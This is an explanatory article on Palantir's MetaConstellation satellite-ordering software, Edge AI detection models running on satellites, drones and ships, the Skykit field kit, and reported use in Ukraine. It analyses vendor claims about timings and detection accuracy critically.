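# Palantir's MetaConstellation, Edge AI and Skykit: ordering satellite images and running AI in orbit and in the field

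## How a unit in the field orders a satellite image

Many private companies sell satellite images of the Earth, and the larger ones each have their own ordering system. Customers of the American company Planet choose among Assured, Flex and Monitoring orders, and can search for time windows in which a satellite could fill an Assured order. Maxar has a separate self-service system, *WorldView Tasking*, for ordering images from its own satellites and tracking those orders. An agency with a staff of image buyers can manage several systems, but a soldier in the field needs one picture of one place within hours, does not care whose satellite takes it, and may have only a laptop and a bad connection.

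Palantir Technologies is an American software company, founded in 2003, that began by building counterterrorism software for US intelligence agencies. Its revenue in 2025 was $4.5 billion, 54% of it from government customers, according to its annual report (*Form 10-K*). Its MetaConstellation software lets a user see which commercial satellites can observe a place, order images from them and study the images. A second product, Edge AI, runs detection models (programs that report where an object such as a ship or a building appears in an image) on the satellite, drone or ship that carries the sensor. The "edge" is where someone collects or uses data, as opposed to a distant data centre. Skykit is a portable kit meant to bring both functions to troops with poor communications. Most of the public detail about these products comes from Palantir and its business partners, which have a commercial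 interest in them.

### What satellites can see, and when

Most satellite pictures are electro-optical (EO) imagery, made from reflected light. They look like photographs and are easy to read, but cloud and darkness block them. Some EO cameras are multispectral and record several bands of light separately, including bands the eye cannot see. In synthetic aperture radar (SAR), the satellite sends out radar pulses and a computer builds a picture from the echoes. SAR works through cloud and at night, but its images are grainy and take training to interpret. In radio-frequency (RF) sensing, the satellite picks up transmissions, such as those from a ship's radar, and the operator works out where the transmitter is. This does not produce a picture of the ground. Airbus' *How is satellite data collected?* also lists infrared and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, among the types on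 the market.

A buyer can look for an existing picture in a company's archive or request a new one by tasking a satellite or other sensor, which means ordering it to observe a given place at a given time. L3Harris' *Advance Tasking* explains that high-resolution satellites look where their operators point them, while the public Landsat satellites sweep the globe in a fixed pattern. A buyer therefore has a good chance of getting a new image of a place, but the chance of getting it within a set period can be poor because the satellite may be in the wrong part of its orbit.

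A satellite about 500 kilometres up circles the Earth in roughly an hour and a half. The Earth turns underneath it, so its next circuit crosses the equator some 2,600 kilometres further west, and it may not come within sight of the same target again for many hours. Cloud can also drift over the target between the planning and the pass. A buyer who can use several companies' satellites waits less because one of them is likely to pass over sooner. If some of those satellites carry radar, the buyer also need not wait for the sky to clear.

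After taking the picture, the satellite stores the data until it comes within range of a ground station and then sends it down, a step called the downlink. Software on the ground turns the raw data, called Level 0, into a usable image. The levels vary between suppliers, but at Level 3 the software has usually corrected the picture for distortion and fitted it to a map. After this processing, the image travels over ordinary networks to the person who asked for it.

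### From a question to an order

MetaConstellation sits between that person and the satellite companies. Shannon Clark, a Palantir engineer, explained it to investors on an earnings call on 12 August 2021, and the transcript is part of Palantir's *Form 8-K/A* (2021), a filing with the US securities regulator. Clark's example was a group of antisubmarine officers who want to watch ports across the Pacific. They start with the ports and the question of whether a submarine has moved, rather than with a satellite.

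Clark said the software then works out which orbiting sensors are available for the request, which means calculating the coming passes over each port. An older image may make a new order unnecessary or serve as a comparison for the new picture. *Updates from Palantir Edge AI in Space* (Ur Rehman and Imig, 2023) showed MetaConstellation displaying a picture of the Syrian port of Tartus from 30 October 2022 beside one from 17 September. So the software can bring up earlier images, though neither Clark nor the two engineers explained how a user searches for them.

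The next step is to pair "mission requirements" with sensors. In *Resilient and Effective Space Capabilities*, a two-page paper from 2022, Palantir promises to automate this step and hide its complexity from the user. A request to watch a port under cloud would go to a radar satellite, and a request to tell one class of ship from another would more likely go to a high-resolution optical one. The software is also supposed to "deconflict" and "sequence" requests. For example, two units may want the same satellite during a pass when its camera has time to turn to only one of their targets. One request then has to take priority, unless another satellite can take the second picture a little later.

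The order must then reach the satellite's operator. Palantir says it partners with government and commercial operators for this purpose. One of them is Satellogic, which has its own fleet of imaging satellites. In February 2022, it agreed to give Palantir's customers access to the ordering interfaces of its Aleph platform for use with MetaConstellation and Edge AI, according to SpaceWar's *Satellogic Announces Strategic Partnership With Palantir Technologies* (2022). These interfaces let software place an order directly, without a person filling in a form on the supplier's website.

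Watching a region continuously takes more than one order. According to Xailient's *Palantir POC*, a marketing page by a small company that supplied Palantir with a detection model, MetaConstellation hands a region over from one satellite or provider to the next as they pass. Palantir's software does not move the satellites, although the page describes them as "automatically reconfigured into the correct orbit". In Clark's account, which the page otherwise follows closely, Palantir reconfigures the software on board.

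When the images arrive, the user opens them in MetaConstellation, marks features on them and compares pictures of the same area from different vendors and sensors. Ur Rehman and Imig describe this part most concretely, with screenshots, so there is least reason to doubt Palantir's claims about it. The scheduling is harder to judge because Palantir names the operations, and in the 2022 paper says it applies AI to them, but does not give the method.

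Satellite scheduling is an old problem in operations research. In the textbook version, each request *i* has a weight *w<sub>i</sub>*. The scheduler lists the passes during which each satellite could serve each request, then chooses the set of observations with the largest total weight, provided that no satellite has to point in two directions at once or turn faster than it can. Good methods for this exist, but the result depends heavily on the weights, which would reflect a general's priority, a customer's contract or the price of an image. The weights therefore matter in practice to an army unit that shares satellites with other paying customers. Palantir's paper contains no weights, prices or rule for choosing between competing requests. Xailient advertises that several customers can subscribe to the same imagery, which raises the operator's income, and mentions automatic re-tasking between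 them, but it does not say whose request comes first.

Other companies also sell access to many suppliers through a single interface. ABI Research's *Online Satellite-Tasking Platform Gaining Momentum* describes SkyWatch, whose suppliers include Planet, Maxar and Airbus, and another platform that instantly quotes a price for each request and has no minimum spend. Palantir probably stands out more for its connection to intelligence software that many military customers already use than for its catalogue.

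### From the 2021 launch to a feature of Gotham

Palantir announced what it then called "the meta-constellation" on that same August 2021 call. Shyam Sankar, then chief operating officer, told investors that the company had used it the month before at the third Global Information Dominance Experiment, a US Northern Command exercise in using data and AI to speed up decisions. He said Palantir had brought together 237 satellites overnight from a range of commercial companies, with hyperspectral (many narrow bands of light), radar and electronic-listening sensors. Sankar called this "operational use", which is a generous description of an experiment, and he did not say how many of the 237 took a picture or how long the pictures took to arrive.

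Slightly more detail is available about a smaller trial with one supplier, the American imaging company BlackSky. On 17 August 2021, BlackSky announced that it had finished a joint pilot project with Palantir, in a statement carried by the trade news site SatNews. The two companies had fed BlackSky's images and analysis into Foundry, Palantir's general data platform, and shown the result to experienced intelligence customers in a series of exercises. BlackSky said its system delivered material to Palantir's customers within minutes of collection and without any human interaction. That time is counted from when the satellite takes the picture, so it excludes the wait for a satellite to pass overhead. The announcement doesn't give the number of images or the average or longest delivery time.

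Three weeks later, BlackSky announced a broader deal: Palantir had committed to buy a stake in it, BlackSky had taken out a multi-year subscription to Foundry, and Palantir's customers would be able to task BlackSky's satellites directly (SatNews, 2021). Five months after that, Satellogic also agreed to use Foundry in its own business and gave Palantir's customers a way to order images. These deals explain how Palantir could quickly assemble a long list of suppliers. They also mean that Palantir planned to own part of one supplier, and sold software to at least two, while offering a product that chooses among suppliers. Nothing suggests that Palantir favoured these companies, but a published rule for how the product chooses suppliers would settle the question.

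Palantir evidently still sells the function it called MetaConstellation, but it is unclear whether the product still exists under that name. Palantir's annual report for 2025 lists four principal platforms: Gotham, its main platform for defence and intelligence customers; Foundry; Apollo, which delivers and updates software; and AIP, which connects large language models to a customer's data. MetaConstellation is not one of the four, although the company also refers to "broader defense offerings" that work with Gotham. SoftwareOne's *Palantir Gotham*, a reseller's listing from early 2026, includes satellite tasking as a feature of Gotham that users can operate by hand or set to run on automatic rules. Without naming MetaConstellation, the listing describes Gotham as integrating with existing constellations and "optimizing hundreds of orbital sensors" to answer time-sensitive questions, nearly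 the same words Clark used for MetaConstellation in 2021.

*The Datafication of War* (2026), by the British campaign group Drone Wars UK, still uses the name MetaConstellation and lists it under its own heading among Palantir's key products, alongside Gotham and Edge AI. Janes, a defence publisher whose reporters spoke to Palantir staff in May 2026, instead used "Palantir Platform", a broader label that also covers targeting.

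The trademark file does not resolve the matter. Palantir applied to register METACONSTELLATION in June 2022, and in October 2023 the US trademark office allowed the application on condition that the company file proof of using the name in commerce. trademarkregistration.app's *METACONSTELLATION* shows that Palantir instead requested and received four extensions up to October 2025. Gleanmark's *METACONSTELLATION Trademark* lists another extension request on 3 April 2026 as the latest event, with the application still pending. Both records end before 10 October 2026, the last date to which extensions could run, so they do not show whether Palantir filed its proof or let the application lapse.

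The delay alone is weak evidence, because a company may sell a product under a name it never registers. But an applicant can get only the first extension by simply declaring that it still intends to use the name. For each later one it must also show good cause. Two and a half years of extensions are odd for a product that Palantir had described as in operational use in 2021. Together with the Gotham listing, they make it likely that the company now treats MetaConstellation more as a function of its larger platforms than as a product to sell separately.

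### Skykit

Skykit is for users who lack the decent connection assumed so far. Palantir (2023) describes it in a short brochure as a way to bring intelligence to forward units with unreliable communications and power. The kit has a ruggedised case and laptop, a satellite internet terminal, power banks and cables, a drone that supplies video, and a trail camera (the kind hunters strap to trees) for watching a scene at ground level. A soldier can carry it, fix it to a light truck or take it in a small boat.

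Palantir offers two versions of Skykit as examples and will change the hardware to suit a customer. Skykit Backpack is as small and light as possible while still providing communications, power and some means of watching the surrounding area. Skykit Maritime is for crews of small boats with little space, and comes with AI for a camera that looks out horizontally. The brochure doesn't list a weight, price or battery life for either.

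The laptop lets a user order images from several commercial constellations at once. Palantir says more than 430 radio-frequency, radar, optical and multispectral sensors are available, and names Planet, BlackSky and HawkEye 360 as providers. This figure is not comparable with the 237 satellites of 2021, because one satellite can carry several sensors. Most of the sensors will be over some other part of the world at any given moment. The brochure describes the same function as MetaConstellation but doesn't mention it by name.

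A satellite terminal transmits as well as receives, so an enemy listening for radio signals can use the transmission to find the unit. Palantir therefore designed Skykit for brief connections in which the user switches the terminal on, downloads what is waiting and switches it off. Between connections, the laptop can keep running detection models, and the user can compare the downloaded satellite images and intercepted signals with what the unit's own drone and camera have picked up. The satellite images reach the unit through a ground station and a cloud service. In June 2023, Ur Rehman and Imig described a direct downlink from a satellite to a copy of MetaConstellation in the field as a possibility for future deployments.

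### The artillery example and its two clocks

In the brochure's one worked example, a field artillery unit is 50 miles (80 kilometres) from an enemy target and wants to look at it before moving closer. Heavy cloud is forecast, so the unit orders both EO and SAR images, from different commercial providers. The SAR radar will work in any weather, and the EO camera will give a more readable picture if there is a gap in the cloud.

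The images reach a commercial ground station within 90 minutes of tasking. Cloud software turns the raw EO data into a finished product in under a minute. Headquarters, which has the better connection, looks at the images as they come in. The forward unit turns on its Starlink terminal for less than two minutes, downloads five EO and SAR images and stops transmitting again. Then the guns move within firing range. By then the unit has already ordered another set of images for battle damage assessment, the check of what a strike hit.

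The stated times add up to about 93 minutes from order to laptop, but that excludes the review at headquarters and the wait until the unit chooses to connect, for which Palantir gives no times. The one-minute processing time is for EO imagery only. Palantir gives none for radar images, which the gunners would depend on under heavy cloud. The total also excludes the time the guns need to move into range, and a parked launcher may have left by then.

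Elsewhere in the same brochure, Palantir promises satellite imagery in under two hours "from image capture". That period starts when the satellite takes the picture and ends when the user receives it, so it excludes the wait for a satellite. The 90 minutes in the artillery example include that wait, because they run from the soldier's order until the data reaches the ground station, but they hold only for a single case. If the first suitable satellite passes overhead six hours after the order, Palantir can keep its two-hour promise even though the soldier waits almost eight hours for the image.

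That case may not have happened. Palantir labels it a "Case study", but a second version of the brochure, Palantir's *Skykit* (2023), includes the same story with a note in small print that any data in it "is notional" and that actual results may vary. The company names no unit, date, place or satellite, so outsiders can't check the 90 minutes against a real satellite pass.

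## Running AI models on satellites, drones and ships

In Palantir's artillery example, the images had to pass through a ground station and a cloud service before anyone could look for the target in them. A satellite with a detection model on board could search the images and send down only the type of object and its position. Palantir (2022) says in its white paper on Edge AI that this is useful to the military because a target may have moved by the time a distant data centre has analysed an image.

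The other reason is that downlink capacity is limited. Gianluca Furano, who leads work on onboard computing at the European Space Agency (ESA), told Intel that each generation of sensors can produce about 100 times as much data as the one before, while download capacity grows only three- to fivefold. Cloud also covers about two-thirds of the Earth at any moment, so satellites use much of their downlink to send pictures of cloud.

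ESA tested a remedy on PhiSat-1, a small satellite launched in September 2020. The satellite ran a model that recognised cloudy images so that it could discard them and send the rest. At first, it kept every image along with the model's decision, and the team on the ground used these to check the model, according to Intel.

Without such a check, nobody can find out what the model missed once the satellite has deleted an image. Satellogic's *Pushing Intelligence to the Edge*, an undated company post about its planned satellites, describes a partial solution. The satellite would keep several days of images on board so that a user could request one later, and it would send a small share of complete images to the ground for retraining the models. It would send alerts over a slow radio channel without waiting for the next ground station, which may be hours away. Someone must still choose how high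 the model's confidence score has to be before the satellite sends an alert. Raising that threshold reduces the number of false alarms filling the channel but causes the satellite to miss more real objects.

### How Edge AI handles a video feed

Edge AI is the software that feeds sensor data to detection models, passes results between them and sends the output to users. The models can come from Palantir, the customer, another company or an open-source project. Palantir also advertises "autonomous decision-making" on the device, but it explains only detection, tracking and data handling in detail.

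Palantir gives the example of a drone with a video camera. Edge AI first decodes the video into single frames, each with its accompanying data. The frames then go to what Palantir calls Micro Models, small models that each have one measurable job. One might steady the picture, another might find vehicles in it, and a third might locate them on a map. A team can retrain or replace one model without rebuilding the rest, and different contractors can supply different parts.

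Micro Models can run in series, with each one working on the previous one's output. For example, the first model finds the vehicles and the second looks only at those parts of the frame to tell a tank from a truck. Both the delays and the mistakes add up. If the first model finds 90% of the vehicles and the second correctly names 90% of what it receives, the pair correctly names 81% of all the vehicles.

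Models can also run in parallel, which saves time because the software waits only for the slowest one. A component called an Ensemble then combines their outputs into one stream. Palantir doesn't explain how the Ensemble treats a ship that only some of the models report. Suppose two models each find 80% of the ships and make their mistakes independently. If the Ensemble reports every ship that either model finds, it catches 96% of them but also passes on the false alarms of both. If it reports only the ships that both find, it passes on fewer false alarms but catches only 64%. Models trained on similar images tend to miss the same ships, so combining them would help less than this.

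Next, a Tracker adds the past path of each moving object and a prediction of where it will go. This suits drones better than satellites, because a drone can watch one road for an hour, while a satellite passes over in minutes and records much less of the path used for the prediction.

Users can replace a model while the video keeps running. Palantir packs each model into a container with the software libraries and drivers it needs, and all the models connect to Edge AI in the same way. Palantir says that if one model crashes, people who rely on the sensor still get the sensor's output. That presumably means the video itself, because when models run in series, a crash would leave the next model without input.

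Edge AI can also combine data from different kinds of sensors. A model could use an intercepted radio signal and a picture to identify military equipment. Several devices could also exchange data over their own network. Palantir says such models can run on spacecraft but gives no results for them.

The device can send all its raw data and detections over a good connection, or a "metadata-only" stream of detections with their latitude, longitude and elevation over a poor one. Palantir says that Edge AI cut the bitrate, the amount of data sent per second, 20-fold "in recent operational testing". It does not say which sensor it used, what quality the original video was, how many objects were in view, or whether the device sent any pictures with the detections.

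By a rough calculation, the saving depends heavily on those conditions. Assume that a video stream uses 5 megabits per second and each detection needs 100 bytes. A device that reports ten objects in each of 30 frames a second sends 240 kilobits per second, about a twentieth of the video. If it reports the same ten objects once a second, it sends 8 kilobits per second, a cut of more than 600-fold. A 20-fold saving is therefore easy to believe, but the figure is little help in comparing Edge AI with other software that sends coordinates in place of video. Both the white paper and the second version of the Skykit brochure also carry a note that any data in them "is notional".

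### Changing models with the state of the sea

*Edge AI + Autonomy* (2022), a Palantir paper for the US Navy, applies the design to ships. It argues that developers too often train a single model to handle every condition a vessel may meet, and that the result is mediocre in all of them. A wave crest can look like a small boat, so a model that works well on a smooth sea may raise many false alarms on a choppy one. Palantir proposes loading a separate model for each condition and letting the vessel switch between them as the sea changes, without interrupting the feed.

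Palantir says its software can switch between competing models and use the one that performs best in the current conditions. But it is hard to know when to switch, because a vessel at sea has no correct answers to score its models against. The software would have to use something the vessel can measure, such as wave height, and rely on earlier tests of which model does better in such waves. Palantir doesn't explain which measurement the software would use, and it reports no trial at sea.

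In the paper's sample workflow for a weak connection, an uncrewed vessel or aircraft spots a possible object, cuts a still image from the video and sends it with the coordinates to a person at a nearby station, who confirms or rejects it. Everything else stays on board until the mission ends and the crew can download it over a better link. The person therefore judges a single image without the surrounding video, and has to wait until after the mission to see any objects the model failed to detect.

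Palantir also offers the Navy a central dashboard that shows which version of each model every vessel carries and lets staff send out new versions or recall old ones. According to Palantir, developers often have to load updates onto one platform at a time, without a full view of what is running where. For a fleet with many kinds of computer, the dashboard may be as useful as the ability to switch between models.

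### The test over Tartus

Palantir and Satellogic first tried Edge AI in orbit in 2021. According to the announcement SpaceWar carried, they updated the software on Satellogic's satellites during the test and worked on a "maritime use-case". The announcement does not say what the software looked for or how well it performed.

The better-documented test began on 1 April 2022, when a SpaceX rocket carried five Satellogic satellites into orbit. One of them, NewSat-27, had Edge AI on board. Satellogic (2022) counted all five in its own fleet of 22 and described the work with Palantir as an "experimental project", although Bloomberg's *Palantir Is Now in Space* (2022) called NewSat-27 Palantir's first satellite.

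The engineers tested the hardware and software until July. By November, NewSat-27 had taken more than 100 images on request with its multispectral camera. Palantir engineers Ur Rehman and Imig, whose update showed the two pictures of Tartus side by side, describe how the satellite handled the second capture, on 30 October 2022.

The satellite took 44 raw frames. Each packed four bands of light into a single channel, but the detection models use a different format, so the software on board converted the frames into six ordinary colour images. Omni, a model Palantir built in-house, then searched these images for buildings and returned 210 detections. For each detection, the software cut out a thumbnail and calculated coordinates. It then bundled the results and secured them cryptographically so that staff on the ground could validate them.

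The software calculated the coordinates from the satellite's telemetry and a global map of ground elevation, also stored on board. It needs the elevation because the camera often looks down at a slant. At 30 degrees from the vertical, a 100-metre error in ground elevation shifts the calculated position by 58 metres. Palantir gives no position error for Tartus. It was still working on its own method for matching images to the map, which it expected to "dramatically increase the accuracy", so there was probably still a good deal of room for improvement.

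Earlier in the programme, the engineers had found a bug in the step that makes the colour images. They sent a small patch to the satellite and updated its software within seven minutes of the upload. Palantir also gives seven minutes as the time taken to process all 44 frames over Tartus. If the satellite has to stop partway through a larger job, the software can resume from a saved point. The repair is good evidence that Edge AI can manage software on a remote device, since an operator cannot recall a satellite to fix it.

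Seven minutes is shorter than the hours-long wait for a ground station, but in that time a satellite 500 kilometres up covers almost 3,000 kilometres of ground, and it drops below the horizon once it is about 2,400 kilometres away. A unit beside the port therefore could not have received the full results directly from the satellite on the same pass. Palantir hoped that its proposed direct downlink would deliver detections "within minutes". To do that for a unit near the target, the satellite would have to process fewer frames, work faster or relay the results through another satellite. The account of the test doesn't include how long the Tartus results took to reach the ground.

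Palantir also does not say how many of the 210 detections were correct. It published neither the model's precision, which is the share of its detections that are real, nor its recall, which is the share of real objects that it finds. If 189 of the detections were buildings and the six images contained 420 buildings, the precision was 90% but the recall was only 45%. Buildings stay where they are, so Palantir could have measured both by comparing the detections with a map or having someone count the buildings in the same images, and it may have done so.

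Buildings are also easier to detect than the ships and vehicles a military user would want to find from orbit, and users rarely need a building's position urgently. Palantir had a newer model for ships. Ur Rehman and Imig report that it identified several near the port "with high confidence", but it ran on the ground, on images the satellite had already sent down. Confidence here is presumably the score the model gives its own detections, which can be high even when a detection is wrong. Palantir planned to upload the ship model to NewSat-27 at the next upgrade.

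### After 2023: an aircraft, a space payload and a balloon

No public report appears to exist of the ship model running on NewSat-27, or of results from any later Palantir test in orbit. In the next demonstration described in much detail, engineers from Palantir and the defence manufacturer L3Harris fitted a fixed-wing aircraft in Loveland, Colorado, with a WESCAM MX-20, a visible and infrared camera system. They connected the camera to Palantir's Sensor Inference Platform, which runs several models together to detect, classify and track objects, much as the white paper's Edge AI does.

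When the two companies announced a wider partnership in October 2024, L3Harris (2024) called this a live flight test and said it had reduced the operator's workload. Neither company published the number of targets, the error rate or the time the operator saved. The test shows that the software can work with a widely used camera. L3Harris says it has put MX-series cameras on more than 270 types of platform. The test is weaker evidence that the software would work on satellites, because an aircraft can usually give a computer more power and cooling, and a technician can reach it after landing. L3Harris and Palantir also said they were investing in processing on satellites, but gave no launch date. A year later, L3Harris (2025) was still presenting the camera and the Sensor Inference Platform as a joint product.

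Palantir's plans for orbit moved to another partner, the American space company Voyager. In February 2024, SatNews reported that the two had agreed to explore AI demonstrations on the International Space Station and on Starlab, a planned commercial station. Voyager Technologies' *Voyager and Palantir Developing AI-Powered Solution for Space Domain Awareness Applications* (2025) describes a more definite project, a system that would use radio signals and images to detect, identify and track other objects in space, partly to warn of collisions. Its targets are satellites and debris, so even a success would be little evidence of how well AI can find ships in a harbour.

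Voyager and Palantir wanted to fly this system on another operator's spacecraft in 2026. They also wanted to take it from level 4, where the components work together in a laboratory, to level 8, where the complete system has passed its tests for flight, on the nine-level scale that space agencies use to rate a technology's maturity. That is a large step for one or two years, and as of early December 2026 there seems to be no public report that the system has flown.

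In March 2026, Palantir announced a partnership with the drone company Ondas and with World View, a balloon maker that Ondas now owns. World View's high-altitude balloon, the Stratollite, flies far lower than a satellite and can watch an area for much longer. Defence Blog's *Palantir integrates AI into stratospheric ISR systems* lists three programmes. Warp Speed helps organise how the balloons are made, AI Flight Director uses weather and flight data to help plan their routes, and SkyWeaver is the only one that puts detection models on the balloon itself.

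Ondas said these systems still had to be tested and validated. In May, World View's chief executive wrote in *Why Mission Autonomy Is the Next Defining Layer of Defense ISR* (Hartman, 2026) that the company was still building SkyWeaver on Palantir's platform and meant it for the group's other vehicles as well as the balloon. Customers for onboard detection continue to sign up with Palantir, but the Tartus capture remains its most detailed public result from orbit.

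### Planet's aircraft detector

Planet, one of the image suppliers Palantir names for Skykit, has since run a detection model on one of its own satellites. On 25 March 2026, Pelican-4 photographed an airport at Alice Springs in Australia from 500 kilometres up. An Nvidia Jetson Orin computer on board then ran a model to detect aeroplanes in the picture. Planet says the model ran a few minutes after the satellite took the picture.

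Planet Labs' *Planet Successfully Runs AI in Space* (2026) reports "80% detection accuracy on raw imagery" for this first attempt, and adds that the company is still working on precision and recall. Palantir disclosed less about Tartus, and aeroplanes are closer than buildings to what a military customer wants to find. But "accuracy" could mean that the model found 80% of the aeroplanes and missed the other 20%, or that 80% of its detections were aeroplanes and the other 20% were false alarms.

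Planet gives the figure for a single scene and does not say how many aeroplanes were in it. If the model found 16 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate at similar airports would be about 56% to 94%. Cloud, snow or a crowded military airfield could lower the rate. Neither company has published a test across many places, so their figures are not enough to tell whose model is better.

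More powerful computers for such work are coming. Jewett (2026) reported in *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* that on 1 December 2026 Nvidia unveiled a version of its Vera Rubin AI platform that it had redesigned for space with SpaceX. Planet wants its satellites to detect objects and fit the images to a map entirely in orbit, then send the results to customers within minutes over fast links between satellites. Such links would avoid the horizon problem that a unit near Tartus would have faced, but Planet described them in April as work in progress.

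## Use in Ukraine and by other armed forces

The main public account of MetaConstellation's use in a war is *How the Algorithm Tipped the Balance in Ukraine*, a column David Ignatius wrote for the Washington Post in December 2022, ten months after Russia's full-scale invasion. Ignatius went to Kyiv, where a visiting Palantir team showed him the company's technology with the approval of its chief executive, Alex Karp. Ignatius concluded that Russia probably could not win against troops supported by such software.

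### What Ignatius saw in Kyiv

Two Ukrainian officers sat at a laptop while a Ukrainian technician operated Palantir's software. The screen showed maps of the front at Bakhmut, overlaid with intelligence mostly from commercial satellites. The technician clicked to bring up thermal images of artillery fire, then a picture of a Russian tank behind a picket fence, which a Ukrainian spy had uploaded.

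Ignatius wrote that in a working operations centre, the officers could then have chosen a missile, an artillery piece or an armed drone to attack a position on the screen, and drones could have confirmed the strike. But this was a demonstration for a visiting journalist. Ignatius does not describe anyone ordering a satellite image or say how old the images on the screen were.

The rest of the column is based on what Palantir and officials told him, and on his own explanation of the technology. He writes that MetaConstellation let Ukraine and its allies see what commercial data was available about a battlefield, and that soldiers could use handheld tablets to request more coverage. He gives no source for the claim about tablets and no example of a soldier using one. *The market for battlefield intelligence* (2022), a blog post from the same month, recommended the column but said it "reads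 partly like an ad from Palantir".

### Forty satellites over Kherson

The column cites Palantir's estimate that in 24 hours roughly 40 commercial satellites would pass over the area of Kherson, a southern city that Ukraine had just recaptured. Palantir said it normally bought from fewer than a dozen satellite companies but could draw on 306 satellites able to "focus to 3.3 meters".

If each of the 40 satellites passes once a day, one comes over every 36 minutes on average. The real gaps are uneven, because many optical satellites pass over a place at about the same time of day, often mid-morning, so that the light is similar in every picture. Even if the 40 passes came at random times, the longest gap in a day would average about two and a half hours.

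Some passes also won't produce a usable image. Suppose 30 of the satellites carry optical cameras and 10 carry radar. If half of the optical passes happen in the dark and cloud blocks two-thirds of the rest, 5 optical and 10 radar passes remain, or one every 96 minutes on average. On some of those, the satellite will be imaging another customer's target.

The count also depends on how far to the side a satellite may look. By a rough calculation, a satellite in a near-polar orbit 500 kilometres up comes within 500 kilometres of Kherson about once a day, so all 306 satellites together would make about 300 passes a day. Palantir's figure of 40 therefore probably covers only its usual suppliers, or only satellites that pass closer to overhead, where the view is better.

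The 3.3-metre figure is presumably the size of the smallest detail a satellite can pick out. A tank's hull is about 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide, so it would fill roughly two pixels. An analyst could see a large ship or a new row of buildings at that resolution but could not identify a tank. Some of the 306 satellites capture much finer detail, but the column does not give their number, which matters more than the total for targeting vehicles.

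### One system in Kyiv, a larger one abroad

Ignatius describes two systems built on the same Palantir platform. The one he saw in Kyiv had a limited set of sensors and AI tools, some of them Ukrainian, partly because of rules on classified information. Ukraine's NATO partners ran a much larger one from a command post outside the country. It could combine commercial images with the West's most secret intelligence. Advisers there used AI to work out where Russian forces were and which weapons would be most effective against them, then sent those locations to Ukrainian commanders.

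This arrangement makes MetaConstellation's contribution hard to isolate. A Ukrainian commander who received only the location of a Russian supply depot could not have told whether it came from a commercial image, a secret American satellite, an intercepted call or a drone. Ignatius credits the recapture of Kherson to precise intelligence that NATO had processed abroad, but he does not say how much of it came from commercial images.

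Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister of digital transformation, told Ignatius that the electronic kill chain had been "especially useful" in freeing Kherson, Izium, Kharkiv and Kyiv from Russian troops. A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to checking the strike, so his praise covers much more than MetaConstellation. His mention of Kyiv is also puzzling if he meant Palantir's work inside Ukraine. Russian troops left the Kyiv region in early April 2022. Karp first met President Volodymyr Zelensky that June and, according to a TIME article carried by Readly (2024), told him at that meeting that Palantir was ready to open an office in Kyiv and deploy its software. Either allies abroad were already using Palantir's platform to help Ukraine in the spring, or Fedorov was including tools from other sources.

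Ukraine had several such tools. Fedorov told Ignatius about eVorog, a chat system through which civilians had sent 453,000 reports, and Delta, a battlefield map with live data. Engineers from the non-governmental organisation Aerorozvidka started Delta, and a defence ministry centre took it over in 2023, according to *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

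There is better evidence that commercial satellite images helped Ukraine than that MetaConstellation did. Bingen's *Extending the Battlespace to Space* cites Ukraine's military intelligence agency as saying that radar satellites of the Finnish company ICEYE had collected data on Russian forces, training grounds and camps. Those images would have been just as useful if another company's software had delivered them. But Dickey and Gleason point out in an article for the US Air Force's Air University that Ukraine's decentralised way of fighting increased the need to process large amounts of data and send it to many more recipients. MetaConstellation could well have helped with that. To measure how much, an outsider would need strike records that show where each target's position first came from and how long each step took, and neither Ukraine nor Palantir appears to have published any.

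### Karp's claim about targeting

On 1 February 2023, Karp said at a company event in California that Palantir was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". Reuters also quoted a spokesperson's explanation that the software helped Ukraine target tanks and artillery, for instance (Dastin, 2023). Neither Karp nor the spokesperson gave a number of strikes or said what "responsible" meant. It could mean that Palantir's software found most of the targets, or that most target data passed through it. The second claim is much weaker, and could be true because of the larger system abroad even if few Ukrainian units used Palantir's products themselves.

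Karp was more careful in May 2026, when he praised Ukraine's targeting system in an interview for UNITED24 Media's *Palantir’s AI Vision Meets Its Strongest Test in Ukraine* and said, "Parts of that system are us, but a large part was built by them". Palantir's share may have shrunk as Ukraine built more of its own software, or Karp may have overstated it in 2023. He had a commercial reason to overstate it, since work in Ukraine has brought Palantir and similar companies a good deal of media attention (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). He also had a reason to give Ukraine generous credit in 2026, because he was visiting Kyiv and speaking to a Ukrainian outlet.

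A British press feature, reposted as Lucorg's *UKRAINE'S SECRET WEAPON*, reports that more than a thousand members of Ukraine's armed forces were using Palantir's software and that the company kept half a dozen staff in the country. It places MetaConstellation "at the heart" of how the software speeds up decisions, but does not say how many of these users used MetaConstellation rather than another part of the software. They worked in brigade headquarters, which fits an intelligence tool for staff officers better than Ignatius's account of soldiers ordering images from tablets in battle.

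### Skykit at the front

Ukraine has reportedly received Skykit, Palantir's portable kit for units with poor communications, but the evidence is second-hand. *Ukrainian Armed Force use Skykit Palantir*, an article by the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, repeats a report by the French magazine L'Express, which cited unnamed sources. Militarnyi presumes that the kits arrived before Palantir officially presented Skykit in January 2023. It does not report how many arrived, which units have them or how those units have used them.

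Militarnyi links Skykit to MetaConstellation, which it says lets a soldier "connect to one of 40 commercial satellites". The number matches Palantir's estimate for Kherson, so Militarnyi may have mistaken a count of daily satellite passes over one area for the number of satellites in the network. Skykit also doesn't connect directly to imaging satellites. Palantir could plausibly have sent some kits, since it had an office in Kyiv and a product made for such conditions, but Militarnyi's article is weak evidence that troops relied on them.

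### Palantir's newer work in Ukraine

By 2026, the best-documented Palantir software in Ukraine was another product, PRISMA. On 31 May, CNN reported from a unit of Ukraine's military intelligence agency that uses it to plan long-range drone strikes on Russia. According to Khomenko's summary of the report, *Inside Ukraine’s Palantir-Powered AI War Room Guiding Drone Strikes Deep Into Russia*, PRISMA collects data from earlier flights, such as where Russia intercepted drones and which areas its radars cover. It then looks for gaps in the air defences and calculates other routes for the next wave. Operators can change flight plans while drones are in the air.

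Satellite images could help such a unit choose its targets, but PRISMA is described as a way to get drones past air defences. Khomenko's account of CNN's reporting does not mention MetaConstellation.

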